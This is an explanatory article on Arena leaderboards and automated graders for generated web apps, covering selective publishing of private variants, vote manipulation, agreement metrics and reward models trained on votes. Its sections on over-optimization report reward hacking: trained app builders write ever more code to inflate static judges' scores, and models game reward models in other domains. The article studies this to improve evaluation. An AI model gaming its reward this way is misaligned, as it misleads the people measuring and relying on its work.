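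Singh and colleagues also ran a small experiment on Arena. They entered two identical copies of a vision model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped. Two identical models with margins like these would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time, so the gap is ordinary noise. But a developer can exploit such noise by publishing only the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about 3% of the time, so one version was probably better at winning votes.

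New votes gradually remove the effect of luck from a model's score. If a model starts with 1,000 test votes and luck has raised its score by 22 points, another 2,000 votes after release reduce that excess to about 7 points, because the error in the first votes doesn't carry over to the new ones. New votes don't remove a real advantage with voters, and Arena sees no reason why they should, since helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

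That defence is weaker for web apps, where quick votes can miss faults such as lost data. If one variant designs better opening screens and another saves users' data more reliably, new votes may confirm the first variant's lead, and the developer would then be selecting for what voters notice.

A developer can tune a model to voters' preferences, as Meta did with Llama 4 in text chat. The version Meta entered on Arena was not the one it released to the public. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the public version to the site.

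Private testing gives companies data as well as scores. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Chatbot Arena data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge, with no human votes. The experiment suggests that training on Arena's prompts helps with similar prompts, but it doesn't show how many votes that would win. Singh and several colleagues work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena replied that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

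### What Arena changed

LMSYS (2024) had already published a policy of testing unreleased models anonymously and sharing the results only with the developer, so private testing was not a secret. After the dispute, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* stated explicitly that developers could test several variants. It also introduced a public list of models retired from battles, because Singh and colleagues had found 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in battles, while only 47 were officially listed as retired.

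In September 2025 Arena began to label a score "preliminary" if it included votes from before the model's release. The label stayed until enough new votes had come in. Arena's policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, adds a rule for models scored shortly before release. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model from the board if the two differ.

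Singh and colleagues mainly proposed that Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants each developer can test, for example to three at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Developers may still test as many variants as the system can handle, and only one of the two models in a battle has to be public. Arena's policy reserves at least 20% of battles for pairs of public models, so unreleased models could appear in up to 80%. Willison criticised Arena's first response for not addressing the central point, that a developer can enter dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best.

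### How few votes decide first place?

When two models have nearly equal scores, a handful of votes can decide which one leads. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched several sets of votes for the fewest votes whose removal would change the winner. Their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and recalculates the scores. The recalculation confirms any change of winner, although removing even fewer votes might also change it.

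| Data | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (text) | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench, human judges (text) | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In the Chatbot Arena case, a top model lost both votes, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large effect on a Bradley–Terry score. If the formula gives the top model a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down 19 times as strongly as a win pushes it up.

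The WebDev Arena result is less alarming than it sounds, because Huang and colleagues removed the 18 votes that most affected the ranking. Removing 18 at random would rarely change it. Luck also shifts a similar number of votes, since a model that plays 1,600 battles against equal opponents will typically win about 20 more or fewer than expected. The finding mainly confirms that the top two models were too close to separate, which overlapping confidence intervals would also show. However, Huang and colleagues did find cases in which the intervals put one model alone in first place, but after removing a few votes it was no longer clearly first.

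They suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. Another possible reason is that it includes only six models, so its top two may be further apart in score.

### Deliberate manipulation

People can also vote to promote a model they favour. Huang and colleagues summarise two earlier studies of Chatbot Arena. Min and colleagues (2025) showed that a few hundred manipulated votes, out of about 1.7 million, could change the top ranks. Another team, which included Arena's founders, found that an attacker could often tell which model had written an answer, so hiding the names does not fully prevent targeted voting. Careless voting also distorts rankings. In a third study, replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

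All three studies concern text chat, and none measured how many votes it would take to change a web app ranking. The web app boards have far fewer votes, so each vote counts for more. But a voter has to wait for two apps and open both before voting, which slows down anyone who wants to cast hundreds of votes.

The researchers who studied recognisable answers recommended user accounts, limits on how often a person can vote, and software that detects suspicious votes. Arena has filters for abnormal voters and revealed identities, and it said in 2025 that it was planning optional logins. Its changelog does not give the number of votes the filters remove or the number of manipulated votes they miss, so outsiders can't judge how well the filters work.

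### Arena's customers

Arena earns its money from some of the companies it ranks. In September 2025 it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives developers and other businesses detailed results based on feedback from Arena's users. By January 2026 the service was bringing in more than $30 million a year, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, announced that annualized revenue had passed $100 million. Constantin (2026) reported in June, in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, that this income depends on how much customers use the service and is not guaranteed to recur. Roof and Drew of The Information list OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the customers.

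Arena has a conflict of interest, as Zhang also notes in *LMArena*, a profile for the investment firm Contrary. A company that depends on a few large developers has a reason to keep them happy. But there is no public evidence that Arena has raised a customer's score.

When LMArena launched the service, it promised to evaluate every model by the same method regardless of commercial interest, to keep the leaderboard free, to reserve a sizable portion of battles for public and open-source models, and to offer flexible prices to non-profit groups. But paying customers could benefit indirectly even if the leaderboard is neutral, because they learn in more detail what voters like and can adjust their next model accordingly.

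The strongest safeguard would be for outsiders to recalculate the scores. Arena has published its ranking code, and in mid-2025 it promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard, including the models' names. Under its current policy, it promises only "a fraction of the data".

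## Does agreement with votes show that an automated grader is right?

Developers of automated graders for web apps usually check them against Arena's leaderboard or against individual human choices. The two checks can give very different results for the same grader. *OCTAVE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-6 Astra to read the source code of generated browser games and decide whether each game met a list of requirements. People then tried some of the games and judged the same requirements. The model and the people agreed on 149 of 241 requirements, or 62%. But when the researchers ranked eight AI systems by the share of requirements they met, the model's judgments and the people's judgments produced nearly identical rankings, with a correlation of 0.95.

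Chance alone would also produce much of the 62% agreement. People considered 75.9% of the requirements met and GPT-6 Astra only 46.9%, and two graders who passed requirements at random at those rates would agree on 48%. Of the 183 requirements that people found satisfied, the model rejected 81. Some of these may belong to games that a person could play but the model had declared unable to run. A reader could not detect these disagreements from the 0.95 alone.

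### How to measure agreement

Pair-level agreement is the proportion of battles in which a grader picks the voter's choice. If it does so in 7 of 10 battles, its agreement is 70%. Without ties, random guessing averages 50%.

If a grader picks the voter's choice in 7 of 10 battles, its agreement is 70%. Without ties, random guessing averages 50%.

Ranking agreement compares two lists of models. Suppose the leaderboard order is A, B, C, D, E and a grader's order is B, A, C, E, D. Model C is in the right place and the other four are each one place off. Spearman's correlation squares these differences:

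Spearman = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × 24) = 0.80

The normalised footrule adds up the differences without squaring them. It then divides by the largest possible total, which is n²/2 rounded down:

footrule = 1 − (sum of differences) / (largest possible sum) = 1 − 4/12 = 0.67

Another measure of agreement is the share of model pairs that both lists put in the same order. Five models form ten pairs, and this grader reverses two of them (A and B, D and E), so the matching share is 80%. Kendall's tau is the matching share minus the reversed share, or 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60.

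The same pair of lists therefore scores 0.80 on Spearman, 0.67 on the footrule, 80% on the share of pairs and 0.60 on Kendall. The measures also have different baselines, since a random order averages 0 on Spearman and Kendall, 50% on the share of pairs and about 33% on the footrule.

### Rankings that resemble the leaderboard

*ArtifactsBench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known claim that an automated grader agrees with crowd votes. Its benchmark has 1,825 tasks. Software opens each generated app in a browser and takes screenshots before, during and after a scripted interaction. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then scores the app from the three screenshots, the model's answer and a ten-item checklist. The resulting ranking had a footrule consistency of 94.4% with WebDev Arena, compared with 69.4% for WebBench, an older benchmark without a visual judge.

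With the usual normalisation, both percentages would fit a list of 12 models. The ranks would then be off by a total of 4 places for ArtifactsBench and 22 for WebBench. A random order of 12 models would score 34% on average, so WebBench is only about halfway between chance and a perfect match.

Zhang and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that older benchmarks miss what users care about. That may be true, but it isn't necessarily a defect in those benchmarks. A benchmark that tests only whether code works should differ from a ranking of preferences wherever users prefer an app that works less well.

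In a more recent comparison, Liu and colleagues ranked 17 models on WebCraftBench and compared the order with Code Arena's front-end board of 10 September 2026. Spearman's correlation was 0.890, which means a typical model was a little over two places off. Part of the mismatch may come from the set-up, since most of the models ran in Claude Code on WebCraftBench but in Arena's own agent software on Code Arena, and some used different levels of reasoning effort.

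Liu and colleagues say the two lists match by tier, with broadly the same models in places 1–5, 6–10, 11–14 and 15–17. A grader that sorted the models into these four tiers perfectly but ordered them at random within each tier would have an average correlation of 0.93, higher than the 0.89 they found. A grader that could only separate the top nine models from the other eight would average 0.75. A correlation of 0.89 is therefore good evidence that a benchmark can tell strong models from weak ones, but poor evidence that it can pick the better of two models a developer might be considering.

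### Why a good ranking is weak evidence

Measured agreement with votes depends heavily on which models are ranked. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on search systems, points out that adding systems of varying quality can inflate the correlation even if the judge struggles to separate the best ones. The ArtifactsBench list runs from a 7-billion-parameter model to the leading commercial models of mid-2025, and almost any sensible grader would get most of that order right.

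A grader may also rank models correctly for the wrong reason. Looks and usability are closely correlated across the WebCraftBench models (0.85) but only weakly across individual apps (0.36), because chance differences between apps, such as an attractive colour scheme or a bug, largely cancel out over 369 apps. Ranking the 17 models by looks alone gives an order that has a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the order by usability, almost as high as WebCraftBench's own correlation with Code Arena. A grader that used only screenshots, without testing whether buttons worked, could therefore rank models fairly well by usability but would be a poor guide to which of two particular apps was easier to use.

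Two graders of very different quality can produce almost the same ranking of models, so the rankings may not show which grader to trust with a single app. Zhang and colleagues compared several automated judges with front-end engineers who had scored apps built by six models for 280 requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the engineers about which app was better in 91% of pairs, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B agreed in 71%. Yet when 24 models are ranked by the published scores from each judge, with a preview version of Gemini, the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.97.

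WebCraftBench provides a similar example with newer judges. Liu and colleagues used Gemini 3.7 Flash to score the recordings that Claude Opus 4.8 had already scored. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, and 130 of the 136 pairs of models kept their order. But the apps failed an average of 6.3% of the functional criteria in Claude's scoring and only 3.4% in Gemini's. At least one of these averages is far from the true failure rate, and the agreement between the rankings doesn't show which.

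A grader can agree with votes without ever opening an app. If it looks up which model built each app and returns that model's Arena score, its ranking of the models will match the leaderboard perfectly. In individual battles between models 150 points apart, always picking the higher-rated one should match about 70% of the votes. Real graders don't normally see the models' names, but they may recognise a strong model's typical code or page layout, which would raise their agreement with votes in the same way.

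An automated judge doesn't always rank models as voters do. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested five judges on 4,000 text-chat battles between nine models. They had predicted that agreement on single battles would be low but that the median Kendall's tau for the rankings would be above 0.8. The median was 0.67. The two best judges put 34 of the 36 pairs of models in the voters' order, while the worst, GPT-6 Luna, put 21 in that order, close to the 18 expected by chance.

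Han and Kim also simulated judges that made the same number of errors, but at random. All five judges' real rankings fell within the range these simulations produced. With only nine models, a ranking can't show whether a judge's errors are random or follow a pattern. This matters because random errors would average out with more data.

### Agreement on individual apps

Comparisons of single pairs avoid much of this problem, because errors on different apps can't cancel out. Four studies of generated apps report agreement between 69% and 91%.

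| Study | What the grader had to match | Best result for an LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues | 6,858 original Code Arena votes | 69.1% |
| Li and colleagues (WebDevJudge) | New labels for 654 WebDev Arena battles | 70.3% |
| Liu and colleagues (WebCraftBench) | 197 votes after annotators had corrected them | 85.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues (ArtifactsBench) | Engineers' scores for apps from 280 requests | 91.0% |

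Chi and colleagues used the votes as people had cast them in July 2026. Gemini 3 Flash matched 65.6% of them when given only the apps' code, 67.6% when also given a screenshot of each opening page, and 69.1% with interaction traces. To make a trace, an AI agent used the app for up to 30 steps, looking at the screen after each one before choosing the next. The model judged every pair in both orders to balance out any bias toward the first app.

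The improvement from 65.6% to 69.1% means agreement with the vote in about 240 more battles. The exception was GPT 5.6 Luna, whose agreement was statistically the same whatever input it received. Chi and colleagues suspect that this model is tuned for code and makes poor use of images. The benefit also varied by type of app. They compared traces with screenshots in 28 combinations of app category and grader, including graders trained on earlier votes. Traces did significantly better in 14 and worse in one, with no clear difference in the other 13.

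WebDevJudge tested mid-2025 models as judges. GPT-4.1 matched the labels most often, at 70.34%, and Li and colleagues found that larger models levelled off at around 70%. People who compared the same pairs matched the labels 84.56% of the time. The judges relied mostly on code. GPT-4.1's agreement fell to 60.6% without the code but dropped less than a point without the screenshot.

Testing the apps did not help in that study. Li and colleagues had an agent work through a checklist in the browser, and its verdicts matched only 60.6% of the labels. The checklists were often too vague or too specific, and the agent misread what happened on the screen. Chi and colleagues found gains a year later, perhaps because agents had improved. But they also used the agents differently, to collect evidence for a separate judge that had the code as well.

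The WebCraftBench result depended strongly on how different the two apps were. Liu and colleagues measured each component of the score in standard deviations, combined the components into an overall score and grouped the battles by the gap between the two apps:

| Gap in overall score | Battles | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.25 | 65 | 73.8% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 52 | 86.5% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 30 | 86.7% |
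| 0.75 or more | 50 | 98.0% |

A grader that behaves like this is more useful than you would expect from its average, because a developer could accept its verdict when the gap is large and ask people about the close cases. But the bottom row covers only 50 battles, so the true figure there could be as low as about 90%.

### Why these percentages can't be compared

WebCraftBench and Gemini 3 Flash with traces had to match different things, so their scores of 85.3% and 69.1% don't show that WebCraftBench is a much better grader.

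The biggest difference is probably the noise in the labels. In the relabelling study on WebDev Arena, votes matched careful annotators' labels about 77% of the time, not counting ties. If the July votes are equally noisy and the errors are independent, a judge that matches 69.1% of them would match about 85% of careful labels, the same as WebCraftBench's result on corrected votes. If the July votes instead match careful labels 87% of the time, the judge would match only about 76% of careful labels.

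Agreement rates also depend on how ties are handled. Chi and colleagues left them out, so a judge that guesses gets 50%. On WebDevJudge, 109 of the 654 labels are ties. A judge that never calls a tie gets about 42% by guessing and about 83% by picking every winner correctly. The human result of 84.56% is therefore better than the same score would be on a test without ties.

Graders can produce ties too. *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (2026) tested judges on 200 WebDev Arena battles in which voters had picked a winner. A judge that scored several qualities separately agreed with the votes 43.3% more often than one that gave a single score. The paper notes that coarse scores often tie. Part of this gain may therefore come from fewer ties rather than better judgement.

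Agreement also depends on the mix of battles. If half of the WebCraftBench battles had been in the narrowest group and the other half in the next, the same grader would have scored about 80%. The ArtifactsBench figure also uses a steadier reference, the median score from several engineers. A grader should agree more often with a median than with one visitor's choice, for the same reason that an average of several measurements is more reliable than one.

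*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) shows that the same judges can rank differently under two reasonable definitions of agreement, even on identical data, so the choice of definition can change which judge ranks first. For example, one study might treat the majority choice as the right answer, while another compares the judge with the full spread of people's ratings.

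### Predicting a preference and finding a fault

In all of these tests, the grader judges which app people prefer or which is better overall. Chi and colleagues tested whether graders can tell if an app works, using their games dataset, which has 323 broken and 89 working requirements. GPT 5.6 Sol was given the code and a list of requirements and asked to label each requirement as working, broken or unverifiable. In one version of the test, it could also play the game.

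| | Code only | Code and playing the game |
|---|---|---|
| Broken requirements identified | 63.0% | 71.1% |
| Working requirements identified | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| Average of the two | 77.0% | 81.6% |

The headline figures, 77.0% and 81.6%, give broken and working requirements equal weight, although the dataset has far more broken ones. The results would be about 69% and 76% as a share of all 412 requirements. Nearly all of the improvement comes from finding more faults. Even when it could play, the model missed 29% of the faults that users had complained about, although it had a list of what to look for. Both versions did much worse when they had to find the broken requirements without a list.

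Traces did not help GPT 5.6 Luna predict votes, but Luna, like the two larger models in its family, was better at checking requirements when it could play the game. The tests also differed in method, because Luna played the games itself when checking requirements but judged finished recordings when predicting votes. Still, a developer who validated Luna only against votes might have concluded that letting it use the apps was a waste of money.

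These labels are also imperfect, because Luna itself drafted the requirements from users' complaints, and this could favour graders that interpret complaints as Luna does. But anyone can check a requirement such as "the character can stand on platforms" by playing, while no such test can show whether a dark background is nicer than a light one.

Graders that read code and graders that use the app also make different mistakes. Li and colleagues tested both kinds on 502 small tasks, such as clicking a particular tab, of which 279 were possible in the app and 223 were not. GPT-4.1, which read the code, and UI-TARS-1.5, an agent that tried the tasks in a browser, were each right 75.1% of the time. But the reported error rates imply that GPT-4.1 judged about 97 of the impossible tasks to be possible, compared with about 42 for the agent. The agent wrongly judged about 83 of the possible tasks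 to be impossible, compared with about 28 for GPT-4.1. The agent is therefore the better choice for catching broken features, even though the two graders are equally accurate overall.

### Who is wrong when a grader and a voter disagree?

Some mistakes are clearly the grader's. When Li and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 the same two apps in the opposite order, it changed its verdict in about one pair in six. At least one of the two verdicts must be wrong in those cases, and we can tell without a human label. The agent that reported a working tab as broken because it couldn't find the tab was also wrong.

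Graders can also take requirements too literally. In one WebDevJudge example, an app was supposed to offer a row of stars for rating a "Demonstration", but it labeled the row "Presentation". A person accepted this as equivalent, while an LLM judge and an agent both rejected it, although their instructions told them to accept equivalent features.

The voter is wrong if they missed something that would have changed their mind. Suppose a grader finds that a to-do list loses its tasks after a reload, and anyone can reproduce the fault. A vote for that app by someone who never reloaded it is poor evidence against the grader. If the voter knew about the fault and still preferred the app, neither the voter nor the grader is wrong about the facts, but they weighed them differently. This may also have happened with the crashing Sudoku.

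What counts as an error also depends on the grader's purpose. ArtifactsBench ranked o3-mini slightly higher than WebDev Arena's voters did. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of o3-mini's code, including how easy it is to extend, which voters may value less. This difference is a mistake in a grader meant to predict votes, but it could be the most useful thing about the grader for a company that has to maintain the app for years.

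Any estimate of how many disagreements are due to voter error depends almost entirely on how noisy the votes are. If a judge matches 69.1% of votes, the voter would be wrong in about 62% of the disagreements when votes match a careful label 77% of the time, but in only 32% when they match it 87% of the time.

Adding more judges doesn't settle whether the judges or the voters are wrong when they disagree. Han and Kim looked at chat battles in which three inexpensive judges had all picked a winner. All three disagreed with the vote in 15.8% of these battles, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements had been independent. Either the judges share a bias or the voter made an odd choice that no sensible judge would have matched. Han and Kim lean towards thinking that odd votes play a large role, because once many votes had been averaged, the three judges shared a wrong conclusion about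 only one of 23 pairs of models. They also cite an analysis by Arena in which the voter agreed with twelve unanimous judges only 60.6% of the time.

When a voter and the grader disagree, someone has to go back to the apps to find out who is wrong. A person who knows neither the vote nor the grader's verdict can test both apps thoroughly and try to reproduce any fault. This person should also check some of the agreements, because reviewing only the disagreements would miss the mistakes that the voter and the grader share.

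### The case for using votes

Despite these problems, votes are not influenced by the person who built the grader, whereas careful labels often are. On WebDevJudge, several of the graders received the same rubrics that had guided the annotators. If a rubric omits saving data, both the annotator and the grader may ignore it, and their agreement will still look excellent. A visitor to Code Arena, who has never seen the rubric, might reload the page and find the data gone.

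Votes also come from real requests. They arrive continuously, so researchers can test a grader on apps from models newer than the grader. The large number of votes also reduces the margin of error, which is about one percentage point on 6,858 battles, compared with about five on the 197 corrected votes from Tencent. A two-point gain from adding a screenshot would be too small to detect in the smaller set.

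Correcting the votes reduces this independence. The corrected votes that Liu and colleagues used are probably more accurate, but the grader's agreement with them no longer measures only its agreement with independent users. Publishing the grader's agreement with the original votes as well would show how much of the 85.3% depends on the corrections.

Comparing a grader with votes is most informative when agreement is low. GPT-6 Luna's ranking of the nine chat models was close to random, so it is not a useful substitute for the voters. High agreement is harder to interpret, because a grader can achieve it by judging well, by sharing the voters' weaknesses, or by recognising strong models.

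### What a validation report should contain

A developer who wants others to trust a grader should first state what it is supposed to measure. If it is meant to measure preference, votes are the natural reference, ideally with several people judging each pair. If it is meant to measure whether apps work, the developer's report needs labels for specific features, with faults that other people can reproduce.

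The report should then describe the labels in enough detail for readers to judge how hard the test was. It should state the number of people per battle, how the researchers treated ties, which battles they excluded, and whether and how they changed the original votes. It should also include a human result on the same apps. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026) is a good example. Its validation covers 18 apps and 1,401 small steps that either pass or fail. Two people tested each app by hand and four AI models tested it as agents, which allowed comparisons between people and models, among people, and among models.

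An average agreement rate can hide the kinds of test on which a grader does badly. *EvoWeb* (2026) checked a browser-based grader against human labels for 300 tests. The grader matched about 88% of the labels overall. It matched 95.0% for the 261 tests that people could assess from screenshots, but only 38.5% for the 39 that required them to inspect the live app. Results broken down by type of check, type of app and the gap between the two apps would be useful, as would separate rates for missed faults and false alarms.

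If the grader comes from the same company as some of the models it ranks, the evaluation should include a second judge from elsewhere. In *OCTAVE*, GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and one of the competitors. It scored itself as meeting 57.1% of the stated requirements and the next system as meeting 44.7%. Li, Xu and colleagues flagged this result and left it out when they named the best performers. GPT-6 Astra is a strong model, so the result may be accurate, but its own grading can't establish that.

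Finally, the report should compare the grader with much simpler ones. One could use only a screenshot of each app's opening page. Another could ignore the apps and always choose the one built by the model with the higher Arena score. The second comparison is especially important if the tested models differ widely in strength. A grader that doesn't match the votes more often than this simple rule may be able to distinguish strong models from weak ones without being able to judge their apps.

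## Can votes train graders and app-building models?

A grader can also learn directly from votes. Chi and colleagues trained one on past Code Arena votes, then used its scores to train a model that builds web apps. Their experiment covers every step from the votes to the trained model, so it is a good test of how much votes can contribute to training.

### From votes to scores

Chi and colleagues modified Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, to output a single number for each app. They trained it on 20,160 battles from before July 2026 and used another 4,460 to choose the best version. The test battles all came from July, so the reward model had to judge apps built by newer AI models than those in its training data.

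For each battle, the reward model scores the winning and the losing app separately. Training then adjusts the reward model to reduce the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −average of log σ( r(x, y_w, τ_w) − r(x, y_l, τ_l) )

- x is the user's request.
- y_w and y_l are the source code of the winner and the loser.
- τ_w and τ_l are their interaction traces.
- r is the reward model's score for one app.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts the difference between the two scores into a predicted chance that the winner wins.
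- The average covers all the battles in the training data.

If the winner scores 1.2 and the loser 0.4, the difference is 0.8, the predicted chance of that result is 69% and the loss is 0.37. If the scores are reversed, the predicted chance falls to 31% and the loss rises to 1.17. A score difference of 1 corresponds to about 174 Arena points.

The loss treats every vote as correct. As on the leaderboard, random misclicks do less harm than faults that most voters miss. In the earlier to-do list example, the app that saved its tasks won only 50.5% of the votes when one voter in ten reloaded the page. A reward model that learned this share perfectly would score that app 0.02 higher than the app that lost its tasks. If half the voters reloaded, the difference would be 0.97.

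With both code and traces, the finished reward model matched about 70% of the July votes, slightly more than the best prompted judge. Chi and colleagues give 70.2% in one place and 70.8% in another. They trained some reward models on each app's full code and others on its main file only, so the two figures probably belong to different versions.

Reward models given no code did nearly as well (69.0%) as those given only the full code (69.7%). The length limit may have hurt the reward model given both full code and a trace, since nearly 60% of its inputs reached the maximum, compared with 10% for code alone.

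### Training an app builder on the scores

Chi and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train an app-building model, which also started as Qwen3.5-9B. The model built eight apps for each of about 14,000 requests, and the reward model scored them. Over 35 updates, the training made apps like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

That comes to roughly 107,500 apps. Judging them in pairs at the Code Arena median of 188 seconds per battle would take people about 2,800 hours.

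The researchers ran the training once with a reward model given only traces and once with one given only code. To save money, a simple program produced the traces by clicking visible controls at random. They left out games, where random clicks rarely achieve much. The test set had 600 requests, spread evenly over the other six categories.

The app builder trained with the trace-based reward wrote 35.7% less code than the one trained with the code-based reward, and more of its apps built successfully (88.5% compared with 81.3%, or about 43 more out of 600). Its win rate against the starting model improved by 6.72 percentage points. If this means that it won 56.7% of comparisons, Arena's formula gives it a rating lead of 47 points, close to the researchers' estimate of just over 50.

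### How much does the gain show?

The 6.72-point gain is relative to the starting model. Chi and colleagues describe the apps from the two reward models as comparable in quality, so traces improved the build rate and kept the code shorter but did not clearly produce apps that people would prefer.

The judge in the final comparison is a larger problem. It was an automated grader that Arena had calibrated to its own data and leaderboard, and the reward model had also learned from Arena votes. If voters overlook lost data, both the reward model and the judge may fail to penalize it. A model that became better at making attractive first screens and worse at saving data could still have gained 6.72 points.

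Chi and colleagues report no live votes on the trained model's apps and no separate test of whether those apps work. Their dataset of broken and working requirements contains only games, so it would not have been a good test.

The comparison also counted only apps that built and rendered. Chi and colleagues argue that this understates the benefit, because the model gets no credit for avoiding failures. That is right if the trained model fails less often than the starting model. But the 6.72 points cover only the requests on which the apps ran, and these may be the easier ones.

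Each reward was used in only one training run. The 7.2-point difference in successful builds is larger than the sampling error of about four points on 600 requests, but another run could have given a different result.

The reward was probably also less accurate during training than the 70% suggests. Chi and colleagues' reward models matched only 67–68% of votes when given traces from random clicking and no code. Those votes were on apps built by different AI models, whose styles may help a reward model predict the winner. In reinforcement learning, the same model builds all eight apps for a request, so the reward model can't use that clue, and the apps are probably closer in quality.

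### Why failed builds needed penalties

Chi and colleagues removed battles with failed builds from the voting data, so the reward model never learned to reject code that fails to build. It might give a high score to elegant code that cannot run because of one missing bracket.

They therefore set the scores for failures by hand. An app builder received −5 if it submitted no build, −4.5 if the build failed, −4 if the environment crashed and −3.5 if the page did not render. Both training runs used these penalties, so the penalties alone can't explain why the trace-based reward led to more successful builds. Code length may be part of the reason, because longer programs have more places where errors can occur.

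Such penalties need to be set carefully because the Bradley–Terry loss does not fix the general level of the scores. A reward model that scores most working apps around −6 could fit the votes just as well as one that scores them around 0. If working apps score around −6, a crash scored at −4 would be rewarded more than most of them.

The penalties also change how much the votes matter. The training method subtracts the average score of the eight apps from each app's score, then divides by the standard deviation of the eight scores. If all eight apps work and their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the adjusted scores run from −1.5 to +1.5, and the app builder gets a clear signal about which apps voters would like.

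If two of the eight apps fail to build and receive −4.5, while the scores of the other six again range from 0 to 1, the failures end up at −1.7 and the working apps between +0.3 and +0.8. Training now encourages even the worst working app, and the gap between the best and worst working apps is less than a sixth of what it was. If each app has an independent 15% chance of failing, 73% of groups contain at least one failure. So in much of the training, the hand-set penalties probably had more influence than the votes.

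### Over-optimization

Even a reward model that predicts most battles correctly can train an app-building model to make bad pages, because training favors whatever scores highest. Suppose voters slightly prefer pages with an animation, and the reward model learns to add a little to the score for each one. The pages people voted on had one or two animations, but training may push the app-building model to use ten, because that scores higher still, although people would hate the result.

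*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as the stage at which a higher score from the reward model means lower true quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it for text by letting one reward model stand in for people and training others on its labels. In reinforcement learning, true quality followed this curve:

quality = d × (α − β × log d)

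Here d is the distance the model has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how much two models' output probabilities differ. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, including its size and how much data it was trained on. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, quality peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7. It falls to 0.98 at d = 5, and the gain is gone at d = 7.4.

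A common precaution is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, but in the 2022 experiments this did not measurably improve the quality reached at a given distance from that point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studied methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, found that correcting for length does not solve the problem either. Smaller models in that study relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

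Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, found the same pattern in counselling and creative writing. The reward model's score kept rising, but results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. To counter this, they had a language model regularly read the latest answers and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. The penalties allowed longer training with better results, and they still helped after the researchers retrained the reward model on the habits they found.

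Chi and colleagues ran only 35 updates and did not penalise distance from the starting model. Their result suggests that brief training on a vote-trained reward can help, but it gives little evidence about much longer runs.

### Code that keeps growing

The clearest example of over-optimization in web apps comes from *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team. The team compared three LLM judges as rewards for front-end code. Two were static and received only code or fixed screenshots. Models trained with these judges wrote more and more styling and JavaScript because this raised their scores.

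A judge who reads an app's code without using the app can easily overrate it. After reading a long function for undoing a brushstroke, the judge may assume that a drawing app has a working undo feature, even if the undo button does nothing.

None of these judges was trained on crowd votes, so the experiment does not show that votes cause code to grow. But the results from Code Arena votes are similar. Chi and colleagues' code-based reward led to about 56% more code than their trace-based one, although both were trained on the same votes. The amount of code apparently depends a great deal on the reward model's input.

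To address this problem, the Qwen team combined a rubric with an interactive judge. The rubric breaks each request into about 26 checks, of which 38% concern function and 13% concern visual quality. The team reports that rubrics also helped human annotators agree and made them less likely to prefer impressive apps that did not work correctly.

The interactive judge uses one model to plan clicks and keystrokes, a browser to carry them out, and another model to compare frames from the recording with the rubric. App-building models trained with this judge got higher test scores, and their code length stayed stable. The judge still receives the source code, so long code could influence its scores, but it can also use the recording to detect broken features, such as an undo button that does nothing.

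A rubric doesn't guarantee good judgement of individual apps. The team tested its static rubric judges on 671 tasks and eight AI models. The judges' rankings of the models correlated with human annotations at 0.81 to 0.905, but the judges matched the annotations on only 34–41% of 15,698 individual comparisons. Ties may explain part of this low figure. The judge that ranked the models better did worse on individual comparisons. Those comparisons matter more for training, because reinforcement learning depends on telling apart apps built for the same request.

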